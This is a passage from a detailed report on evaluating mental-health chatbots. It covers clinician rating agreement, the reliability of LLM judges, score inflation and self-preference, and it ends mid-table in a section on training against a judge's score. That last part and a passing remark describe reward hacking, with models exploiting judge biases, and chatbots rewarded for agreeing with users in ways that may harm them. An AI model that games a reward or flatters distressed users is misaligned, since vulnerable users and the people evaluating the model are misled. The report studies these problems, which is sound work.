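The average is about four criteria per conversation, compared with around ten in DistressBench, Scale AI's test on suicide and self-harm. With so few criteria, the score depends heavily on the choice of weights. Under DistressBench's scoring rule, a reply that missed only the heaviest of four criteria weighted 10, 5, 5 and 2 would score 12/22, or 55%.

Specific criteria can also hide disagreement, because two clinicians may agree perfectly on whether a reply meets a criterion but disagree about whether the criterion should be used. The developer can check for this by having two clinicians independently write criteria for the same 30 conversations and counting how many criteria match.

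Even many specific criteria may not distinguish good models from one another. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) takes 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark. Clinicians adjudicated the selection. Three language models from different companies judged 20 models on these conversations, and the leading models were statistically tied. The developer's two versions may well be more alike than those leading models.

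An evaluator can't write specific criteria for every real conversation. At MentalHealthBench's rate, 10,000 transcripts would need about 43,000 criteria. Specific criteria suit simulated users better, because one set can serve every conversation with the same simulated person. For real logs, the evaluator can use a general scale and add yes-or-no questions about recurring situations, such as "Did the chatbot ask directly about suicide when the user hinted at it?"

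### What 100 professionals faulted

Li and colleagues had a large panel rate answers on general scales. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a site where therapists answer the public, with five questions on each of 20 topics. Each question had four answers, one from each of three language models and the therapist's answer with the most upvotes on the site. They recruited 100 professionals through the freelance platform Upwork and checked their credentials. Each professional rated the answers to five questions, so every answer had five raters, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

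| Average rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Therapists on the forum | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 | 0.82 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| Specificity to the person (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 0.75 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 | 0.72 |
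| Gives unauthorised medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% | – |

The therapists' low scores are weak evidence of how they work with clients, because they wrote these answers before 2022 as informal posts to strangers. Readers chose the winning answers by upvoting them.

The professionals also explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted the complaints into seven kinds. GPT-4.1 then used these kinds to label every answer that the professionals had rated 2 or less overall. GPT-4's low-rated answers were most often unconstructive (49%) or barely personalised (41%). Gemini's most often lacked empathy (44%). Two-thirds of Llama's overgeneralised or made assumptions about the person, as did 47% of the therapists'. Llama had by far the highest average rating, so its two-thirds figure is presumably based on a small number of answers.

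The "medical advice" row depends on a debatable view of what an AI should do. Raters flagged recommendations of specific drugs, but also suggestions of therapy techniques such as CBT or mindfulness, because they thought a professional needed to tailor and oversee these. On the CTRS, a chatbot earns points for using CBT techniques, so one panel could reward a reply that another counts as a safety problem.

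Nine language models judged the same answers with the same rubric, and most gave higher scores than the professionals. These judges often gave model-written answers perfect or near-perfect marks for factual consistency, and they gave every source the lowest toxicity score, even where experts had flagged harmful content. Li and colleagues also stress that every judge rated Gemini above GPT-4 on overall quality, while the experts ranked Gemini last among the models. That reversal means little, because the experts' averages for the two differ by only 0.02 points. Most judges also failed to identify any of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two experts had flagged, which is more worrying.

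The judges also did poorly on a more focused task. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific faults, such as naming a medication or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered them, and five other practitioners labelled the 1,080 answers. GPT-5 suggested therapy techniques in 85% of its answers to the questions designed to provoke that fault. It suggested specific medication in 47% of its answers to the medication questions.

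Eight language models then labeled the same answers, and the best had an F1 score of 0.50 against the practitioners' labels. This is a weak result, because the practitioners found the targeted fault in about 26% of answers, averaged across models and faults, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.42. Flagging none would give an accuracy of about 74%, which matches the highest accuracy of any of the eight models.

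### Agreement on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses involving severe mental health symptoms, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These figures are not corrected for chance. If the reviewers called half the responses desirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and if they called 80% desirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

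The reviewers also found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians can make quite a lot of random errors and still identify the better model in a comparison like this. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of responses at random. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, about the middle of OpenAI's range. If the old model really gave undesired responses 40% of the time and the new one 20%, the clinicians would report 43% and 29%. They would see a fall of about a third instead of a half, but would still pick the better model. That isn't guaranteed if the disagreement isn't random.

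### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues examined this kind of disagreement. They wrote 90 prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. After their training session, the three psychiatrists independently rated the 360 responses on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each one.

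| Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
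| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All scales pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor under the guideline the researchers used. All the single-rater figures fall below 0.40, and the pooled figure means that differences between responses accounted for only about 27% of the variation in ratings.

The psychiatrists disagreed about every subject, and somewhat more about dangerous ones. Their ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.602 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

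The very low alpha for boundaries came largely from Rater C, who gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and so barely ranked them. Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. Alpha falls below zero when raters use different parts of the scale, so the negative value doesn't mean that they ranked the responses in opposite orders.

These results are much lower than the alphas of 0.72 to 0.83 in CounselBench, but the tasks differed. Li and colleagues computed alpha separately for each question and averaged the results, so their figures describe agreement about four answers that a rater saw side by side. Those answers also varied widely in quality, and wider differences raise an ICC even if the raters are no more careful. With a rater-noise variance of 0.6, the ICC is 0.25 if the variance between responses is 0.2, and 0.71 if it is 1.5. The developer's two versions will probably resemble each other, so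 she should expect agreement closer to the Stanford figures.

### Noise or different philosophies

One explanation for the low agreement is that the raters needed more training and a better rubric. Ninety minutes of training is short for eight scales, and the psychiatrists don't seem to have distinguished between the scales. Their ratings for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, even though a suggestion can be very harmful but unlikely to be followed. Clinicians who applied the narrower suicide-risk rubric in VERA-MH agreed much more. Jafari and colleagues concede that further calibration might have reduced some of the differences.

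They favour another explanation, that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but disagreed about what good care is. In interviews after the rating, Expert A prioritised avoiding harm and generally passed any response that wouldn't hurt anyone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person leave the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and wanted it to be explicit about its limits. A longer training session might have made the scores more similar only because two of the psychiatrists gave way to the third.

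The interviews are useful evidence, but people can usually find a philosophy to justify scores they have already given. Each philosophy was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that person's habits. The researchers interpret Rater C's high scores on the two harm scales (4.73 and 4.78) as a sign that Rater C saw the most potential for harm, but this seems to conflict with the published rubric, where a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used that version, Rater C saw less potential for harm than anyone else on the panel and was strict only about other qualities.

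Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, so the disagreement isn't limited to three people. The poll doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because an audience voting on vague scales without shared training might split for either reason.

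The boundaries scale suggests that both are partly right. Expert C gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They could probably have agreed on nearly every response if they had answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder should lower the score. Better criteria can remove confusion about what a rater is looking for and leave the disagreement about values visible.

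Some of the disagreement may have come from missing information. Expert B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. A blunt answer might suit a man who has asked the same question for a week but frighten a fifteen-year-old. The developer could reduce this kind of disagreement, which doesn't come from the raters' training or philosophy, by giving them the earlier conversation or a short profile of the user.

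A better test would recruit several clinicians of each orientation and train them in stages. If training raised agreement across the whole panel, noise would be the better explanation for their disagreement. If agreement rose only among clinicians with the same orientation, the differences in philosophy would be real, and averaging the panel's scores would hide them.

### How many raters are enough

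If the disagreement is noise, the developer can reduce it by averaging over more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters when one rater has a reliability of *r*:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, three raters reach

3 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.56

Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability *R*:

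k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, this is 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2) = 9.3, so she would need ten. For the boundaries scale in the Stanford study, she would need 42.

| Raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.3 | Reliability if one rater has 0.087 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 42 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

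Extra raters also make it easier to detect a link with outcomes. Suppose true quality correlates at 0.3 with users' later PHQ-9 scores. Given the pooled reliability in the Stanford study and the PHQ-9's reliability of 0.84, the developer would observe a correlation of about 0.14 with one rater, 0.20 with three and 0.24 with ten.

Averaging clinicians' scores works because random errors cancel. If one clinician is tired and marks a reply too low, and another skims it and marks it too high, the mean of ten such scores is still close to what a careful reader would give. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. If every clinician mistakes length for care, long replies will still score too high with a larger panel, even though the average will look more precise.

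Differences in clinicians' philosophies don't cancel out either. Suppose some clinicians believe that a chatbot must always mention that it is an AI. They give a reply with the reminder a 5 and the same reply without it a 2. Others think the reminder pushes a distressed person away, so they give the reply with the reminder a 2 and the one without it a 4.

| Panel of three | Reply with reminder | Reply without reminder |
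|---|---|---|
| Two who want the reminder, one who doesn't | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| One who wants the reminder, two who don't | 3.0 | 3.3 |

One appointment to the panel changes which reply it prefers. Hiring 300 clinicians in the same proportions would give the same averages more precisely. The Spearman-Brown formula could correctly give such a panel a high reliability, because a second panel with the same mixture would reproduce its scores. But the scores would measure the mixture of opinions on the panel, and neither group would recognise them as its own judgment. Jafari makes the same objection in Stanford HAI's article, arguing that averaging scores from three, ten or a thousand experts who disagree doesn't lead to the truth.

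Raters who differ only in how strict they are pose less of a problem. Averaged over all the scales, Rater A's scores were about half a point higher than Rater C's. The ICCs in the Stanford study measure absolute agreement, so such a gap lowers them. But if every clinician rates both versions of the chatbot, a rater who marks everything half a point lower doesn't change the difference between the versions. The developer should therefore look at each rater's average for each version before worrying about a low ICC. If three clinicians give version A 4.3, 3.8 and 2.4 and version B 4.0, 3.5 and 2.1, they disagree about how good the chatbot is, but all prefer version A by 0.3 points.

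### When to adjudicate

Adjudication makes sense when a disagreement has a correct answer. One clinician may have missed the sentence in which the chatbot gave a crisis number, or not known that the number doesn't work in the user's country, and a second look at the transcript will settle the matter. Clinicians may also disagree about whether a chatbot should tell a suicidal person what to do or stay with their feelings for longer, and rereading the transcript can't resolve that. Jafari and colleagues argue that in such cases adjudication produces a false consensus, because one of the experts has to give up a defensible view of care.

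Counting votes avoids the argument but can lose information. When Li and colleagues tested whether language models could find problematic sentences, they used only sentences that at least two experts had flagged. This is a fair test of the model as a judge, but a developer who applied the same rule to her own transcripts would discard every danger that only one clinician noticed. Stanford HAI describes the opposite policy, in which people review a response more closely when there is disagreement about it. The developer's sample of 300 conversations is small enough for someone to reread every one that even a single rater called unsafe.

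For everything else, she can keep the scores separate and report each clinician's preference and the reason for it. Suppose two prefer version A, but the third prefers version B because only B mentions that it is an AI. Averaging the scores would hide that objection. With separate scores, she can add a sentence to version A saying that it is an AI, and have all three rate it again.

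## Scoring by a language model

The developer's clinicians can score perhaps 300 of her 10,000 conversations. An LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations against a rubric, could score all 10,000 overnight. *TherapyGym* puts the cost of judging 17,920 short dialogues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about $576. At that rate the developer would pay around $320 for the whole set, or more if her conversations are longer. She still needs the clinicians' 300 scores to tell whether the judge's scores are valid.

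### How to build a judge

An evaluator first has to decide how much of a conversation the judge reads and how much it scores at once. *TherapyGym* uses a judge called TherapyJudge, which reads a whole ten-message dialogue before scoring it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), because that scale was made for whole sessions. A judge that saw one reply at a time would miss failures that develop gradually, such as the validation spiral.

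The judge can also score the rubric in parts. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, language models used 60 yes-or-no items to rate hour-long sessions of CBT for psychosis between real therapists and patients. When Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, scored the items in ten groups of six instead of all at once, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.72 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Gemma 4 26B, a larger model, did about equally well either way (0.67 in groups and 0.69 all at once), so the developer should try both.

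The wording of the rubric also affects how well a judge's scores predict expert ratings. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, studied 195 simulated conversations in which medical students advised patients and trainee teachers talked with parents. They used the judges' scores to predict an expert's overall rating. When they asked a judge about generic qualities such as empathy and clarity, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the expert ratings. When they asked the same model about techniques and qualities from the experts' own rating forms, the correlation was 0.42, though the second prompt was also longer, which may have helped. In a pilot with 30 sessions, the forms' question about overall impression reached 0.26 to 0.28 when copied word for word and 0.35 when rephrased.

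Suppose the developer adapts the CTRS item for agenda. Like the original, her version describes only the even scores.

| Score | Agenda |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chatbot set no agenda |
| 2 | The agenda was vague or incomplete |
| 4 | The chatbot and the user agreed on an agenda with specific problems |
| 6 | They also set priorities that suited the time available, and kept to them |

For version A's exchange with the woman who dreads her talk on Thursday, the judge should return something like this:

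```
{
  "item": "agenda",
  "evidence": "What should we work on tonight, the talk or the feeling of being a fraud?",
  "reasoning": "Offers two specific problems and lets her choose. Makes no plan beyond that.",
  "score": 3
}
```

The judge quotes its evidence before giving a score because a language model writes its answer in order, so a quotation written after the score cannot influence it. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, quoting first raised Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.72. Gemma 4 26B also improved, but a smaller Gemma model did not. Adding a second round, in which a model playing a clinical supervisor criticised the ratings and the judge revised them, lowered Qwen's accuracy to 0.65.

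Requiring the judge to quote the transcript also lets the developer catch invented evidence, because a text search will show whether the quoted words appear there. The judge can't quote an omission, so if the chatbot never asked about suicide, the judge should quote the user's hint about suicide and the reply that ignored it.

Examples in the prompt have mixed effects. In *TherapyGym*, short examples of each skill raised Claude 3.7's average rank correlation with experts from 0.51 to 0.56. They didn't change o3-mini's average, but its correlation on the feedback item fell from 0.47 to 0.19. Including whole dialogues with the experts' ratings made the judges substantially worse, possibly because the prompt became too long.

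The developer can do two more checks without clinicians. One is to run the judge several times on the same conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) ran four judges five times each, and each judge's scores were consistent across runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.92 and 0.98. With so little random variation, averaging repeated runs would add almost nothing, and it wouldn't correct a judge's consistent errors. The other check is whether the scores vary, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 can't help anyone choose between two chatbots. Hallmen and André tried each candidate judge on 30 sessions and rejected any whose scores had an average standard deviation below 0.35 on a five-point scale.

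After that, the developer needs her clinicians' scores. She could use 100 of the 300 conversations as a calibration set for trying different models and wordings, and keep the other 200 for a single test of the judge she chooses. If she tunes and tests on the same conversations, the result will partly reflect how well the prompt happened to suit them. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* compared 45 combinations of model, grouping and reasoning on the same 30 expert-rated sessions, so the 0.72 for the best one is probably a little too high. Hallmen and André avoided this problem by choosing their judges on two sets of conversations and testing them on the third.

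### How closely judges match clinicians

TherapyJudge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the ratings of two CBT practitioners, both co-authors of the paper, on 116 simulated CBT dialogues. This average covers nine of the eleven CTRS skills. The researchers dropped guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques because the practitioners agreed too little on them. The practitioners' ratings of the other nine skills had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other, so the judge agreed with the practitioners almost as closely as they agreed with each other. But only 23 dialogues had two human ratings, and the judge's correlation with the practitioners varied widely by skill. It was 0.67 for collaboration and only 0.30 for agenda.

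*TherapyGym* also tested the judge on 133 conversations between human counsellors and clients from AnnoMI, a public dataset that labels 110 of them as high quality and 23 as low. The judge, this time without examples in its prompt, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93, which means it would score a random high-quality conversation above a random low-quality one 93% of the time.

That test is easier than it sounds, because AnnoMI's conversations demonstrate good and bad motivational interviewing, and the bad ones are meant to be recognisably bad. The judge also used a scale designed for a different treatment, CBT. Its scores averaged 27 out of 66 for the high-quality conversations, far below the 40 that marks competent CBT, and about 8 for the low-quality ones. The gaps in interpersonal effectiveness and understanding were among the widest, so the judge may mostly have been detecting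 which counsellors were rude or not listening. The developer's two versions are both polite, so they will be much harder to tell apart.

Bentley's validation of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk evaluation, produced the strongest agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement with one another was 0.77. Four language models used the same detailed form, and their agreement with the clinicians' majority rating ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. The models' agreement with one another was 0.78. A majority rating contains less noise than one clinician's rating and is therefore easier to match, so these figures don't show that the models were better raters than the clinicians. When Bentley added GPT-4o to the panel as a fourth rater, overall agreement was almost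 unchanged at 0.76.

The judges caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that a majority of the clinicians had marked as having high potential for harm. On the dimension for respecting the limits of an AI, GPT-4o gave the worst rating to 3 of the 90 conversations (3%), while clinicians gave that rating in 37 of their 270 ratings (14%), mostly because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. A developer who looked only at the overall agreement of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians wouldn't know that GPT-4o tended to overlook diagnoses. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so clinicians from elsewhere may agree less.

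Real sessions seem to be harder to judge. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, two expert supervisors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, but the researchers' preferred language-model judge agreed with the experts at only 0.46. The transcripts were long and didn't capture the therapist's tone of voice, and software had removed names and places that sometimes mattered.

TherapyJudge's safety flags catch most problems but raise many false alarms. Experts found that the chatbot had failed to address a crisis in 26 of 97 dialogues. The judge flagged 21 of those, along with 31 of the 71 dialogues that the experts had passed. If 1% of the developer's 10,000 conversations contained such a failure and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 81 of the 100 failures and about 4,300 conversations without one. The real number of false alarms should be lower because most conversations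 don't resemble a crisis, but clinicians would still have to read many harmless transcripts to find the dangerous ones.

### Inflated scores and the top of the scale

Language models tend to give generous scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) measured how generous they are using MentalAlign-70k, the largest comparison in this field. Each of 1,000 messages from people seeking support had ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

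The table gives the range across the four judges. Consistency measures whether a judge and the experts rank the nine language models the same way, and absolute agreement also requires similar scores.

| Quality | Consistency (ICC) | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Judge's average minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
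| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges did best on guidance and informativeness, perhaps because a numbered list of steps is easy to recognise. They inflated empathy scores most. Their consistency on empathy looks high, but the estimates are very uncertain because there were only nine models to compare. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

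The narrow range of the experts' safety scores partly explains the judges' poor results for safety. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. When almost every reply is safe, small disagreements are enough to change the models' ranking. The judges are still no more useful for measuring safety, but they might have done better on a test with more dangerous replies.

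All of these ICCs compare averages over many replies. For single replies, the errors that Badawi and colleagues report mean that judge and expert typically differ by 0.7 to 1.2 points. A judge can therefore be good at identifying which chatbot gives more guidance on average but unreliable at rating the quality of a single reply.

Scoring both versions too high by the same amount wouldn't change the difference between them, but the judge can't score above 5. Suppose clinicians would give version A 3.9 for empathy and version B 4.6, and the judge adds 0.8 to each, up to that maximum. Version A gets 4.7 and version B gets 5.0, so the difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3. Subtracting 0.8 afterwards would not recover the lost difference, but the developer can reduce the problem by adding descriptions that make the top score hard to earn.

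### Length, jargon and the judge's own family

A judge might also give higher scores for things unrelated to quality, such as jargon or length. *TherapyGym* tested both on 320 sessions. Adding CBT vocabulary to the therapist's messages raised the average number of such terms from 1.9 to 6.4 but barely changed the judge's score, which went from 0.232 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the messages longer had equally little effect (0.227). This is good evidence that jargon and length didn't inflate the scores from Claude 3.7 with this prompt. They might inflate another judge's scores, and the test takes little work to repeat.

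Researchers also worry that a model will favour replies from its own family. The three judges in *HealthBench-Psych* came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their raw scores for their own families differed considerably from the other judges' scores, some higher and some lower, but most of this came from how strict each judge was in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored the average model 0.077 above the panel's mean on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher scores than the other judges to Google's models and other companies' models alike. After subtracting each judge's usual leniency or severity, *HealthBench-Psych* found no clear self-preference.

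As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with Bentley's clinicians much more closely on conversations with GPT-4o (0.92) than on those with Gemini 3 (0.71). This may be because GPT-4o's replies were easier to rate, rather than because it gave its own replies special treatment. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern.

Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, had eight judges rank three models and human therapists for empathy on the CounselBench questions. Six judges put GPT-4.1 ahead of Llama 3.3, and the two that put Llama 3.3 ahead were both Llama models. A difference in overall strictness can't explain the reversed order, but two cases are weak evidence that judges score models from their own family higher. A developer can guard against this possible bias by choosing a judge from a different company than the one whose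 model powers the chatbot, or by using judges from several companies and checking whether they agree.

### When the judge itself changes

Companies retire old models, so the model a developer uses as a judge may become unavailable. Sprigler and colleagues had this problem when they tried to reproduce MentalChat16K, an earlier mental health benchmark. They replaced its original judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the new judges score the same replies. The new judges gave lower scores on nearly every quality. Scores for active listening, empathy and holistic understanding fell most, while scores for safety changed less.

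If the developer had scored version A in the spring with the old judge and version B in the autumn with the new one, version B would have looked colder even if the replies were the same. She should keep the transcripts and score both versions again whenever the judge changes. She also needs to test the new judge's agreement with her clinicians, because the earlier figure applies only to the old judge.

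Two language models can score the same replies very differently. Sprigler and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 score the same replies with the same rubric. For overall quality, ChatPsychiatrist, a specialised mental health model, averaged 3.1 out of 10 from Gemini and 7.4 from Llama. The judges also disagreed on yes-or-no questions. Gemini flagged unlicensed medical advice in 26% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama 3.3 flagged it in 1%.

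### Rankings and absolute scores

Judges often rank models in a similar order even when their scores differ. Both of Sprigler and colleagues' judges scored ChatPsychiatrist well below GPT-4.1, though one gave GPT-4.1 an average of 9.3 and the other 8.6. In *HealthBench-Psych*, which compared 20 models, the rank correlations between judges (Kendall's tau) were 0.926 to 0.947, so any two judges ordered only five to seven of the 190 pairs of models differently.

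A rule such as "release any model that scores above 0.6" would be much less dependable. A model that averages 0.58 across the panel would get about 0.66 from a judge as lenient as Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.54 from one as strict as Claude Haiku 4.5. That 0.12 gap is about seven times the gap between the first and fifth models in the ranking (0.627 and 0.610).

The agreement on order is also less reassuring than it looks, because the 20 models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.18 and which even a simple judge could rank last. The developer's two versions may be as close in quality as the five models tied at the top, so she should check how often the judge and her clinicians prefer the same version when both versions have talked to the same simulated user.

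The ranking also depends on how the quality being judged is defined. Sprigler and colleagues compared three similar-sounding qualities from different benchmarks: how specific a reply was to the person, how relevant it was, and how well it showed active listening. Among ten models, an instruction-tuned Mixtral came fifth for specificity, second for relevance and third for active listening. They concluded that differences in definition accounted for more of the disagreement between benchmarks than the choice of judge did.

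The German study is the clearest example of a judge that can rank conversations but not score them. Hallmen and André's best system combined the scores of four small language models with some information about voice and facial expression, though the language models accounted for nearly all of its performance. When trained on two sets of conversations and tested on a third, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings. Surprisingly, this worked better than training it on the third set itself (0.42), perhaps because the experts' rating forms had a lot in common.

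But the predictions bunched in the middle. Conversations that experts rated 2 out of 5 got an average prediction of 3.3, and those they rated 5 got 3.9. A teacher could use this system to decide which students' recordings to watch first, but a student who saw the predicted score might think that a poor conversation had gone quite well.

Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, used an LLM judge to compare therapists' replies from real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy with alternatives written by three language models. This therapy helps people act on their values while making room for painful feelings. The judge rated GPT-5.2's replies above the therapists' for understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and fit with the therapy. Eleven professional psychotherapists reached the same verdict.

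The psychotherapists ranked GPT-5.2 and the human therapists in the same order as the judge did, which supports the judge's ranking. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would be a better therapist, or even a competent one, because both the judge and the psychotherapists rated isolated replies. "And what did you do then?" may be the right question forty minutes into a session, but it will seem inadequate next to a paragraph that expresses understanding. If the format favours the paragraph, it does so for both kinds of rater, so their agreement can't reveal the bias.

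### Why agreement doesn't guarantee prediction

Even a judge that scored conversations exactly as clinicians do would repeat any mistakes they make. Suppose clinicians give higher marks to conversations that end with a homework exercise, but most users never do the exercise and feel no better for getting it. If the judge learned this preference, its scores would match the clinicians' but would not predict users' wellbeing.

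An imperfect copy could do better or worse than the clinicians. Suppose the clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.17 with users' improvement, which is the figure Power and colleagues found for competence in human therapy. If the judge's scores correlate with the clinicians' at *a*, the judge's own correlation with improvement must lie in this range:

0.17*a* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − 0.17²))

| Judge's correlation with clinicians | Lowest possible correlation with improvement | Correlation if the judge's departures from the clinicians are unrelated to improvement | Highest possible |
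|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | −0.28 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The extremes are unlikely, but they show that agreement with clinicians guarantees little about outcomes. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with clinicians' scores shares 81% of its variation with them. If the other 19% came from rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with its users, and such agreement harmed them, high scores could go with worse outcomes. Agreement with clinicians would rule out a negative correlation with outcomes only if it were above 0.985, far higher than in any of these studies.

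Agreement between language-model judges is even weaker evidence that their scores measure therapeutic quality. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may give high scores to the same style of support. Three judges that all score long, warm replies highly will rank 20 chatbots almost identically, whether or not those replies help anyone.

Testing whether a language model judge can separate known groups of sessions also doesn't show whether its scores predict outcomes. The judge in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* scored 57 sessions of CBT higher than 45 sessions of supportive conversation from the same therapist, with clear differences on four of five CBT skills. It also detected more social skills training in the last two weeks of another trial, when the manual prescribed it. These results are good signs that the judge can recognise prescribed techniques,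 but adherence to those techniques hardly predicts outcomes in human therapy.

Experts and clients can also disagree about the same conversation. In Hallmen and André's two sets of medical conversations, the actors who played the patients rated the students, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.33 and 0.47. The automated system's ratings correlated more strongly with the experts', at 0.49 and 0.52. If patients notice something that experts miss, tuning a judge to match experts may leave it out of the judge's scores too.

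A judge can also seem to predict more than its agreement with experts would suggest. GPT-4's alliance ratings in the text counselling study by Li, Lu and colleagues may be an example. They correlated at 0.50 with the experts' ratings and at 0.30 with clients' reports. The second correlation would have been only about 0.11 if the experts' ratings had predicted clients' reports about as well as observers' alliance ratings usually predict outcomes (0.22), and if GPT-4's differences from the experts had been unrelated to those reports. GPT-4's ratings may reflect something useful that the experts overlooked, or merely clients' good moods, and their agreement with the experts' ratings can't show which.

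## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

So far the developer has used her judge only to compare finished versions, but she could also use it to train a new one. The model would hold thousands of conversations with simulated users, the judge would score them, and the training algorithm would adjust the model to make high-scoring conversations more likely. A judge that ranks existing chatbots well can work poorly for training, because training can produce conversations unlike the ones she tested it on.

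### How a good score goes bad

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Noise tends to average out over thousands of conversations, but a bias pushes the model the same way every time.

Suppose the judge gives warmth four times as much weight as useful challenge, such as asking the woman who dreads her talk on Thursday how her later talks went. Users actually benefit somewhat more from the challenge:

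judge's score = 0.8 × warmth + 0.2 × challenge

benefit to the user = 0.4 × warmth + 0.6 × challenge

| Chatbot | Warmth | Challenge | Judge's score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chatbot 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
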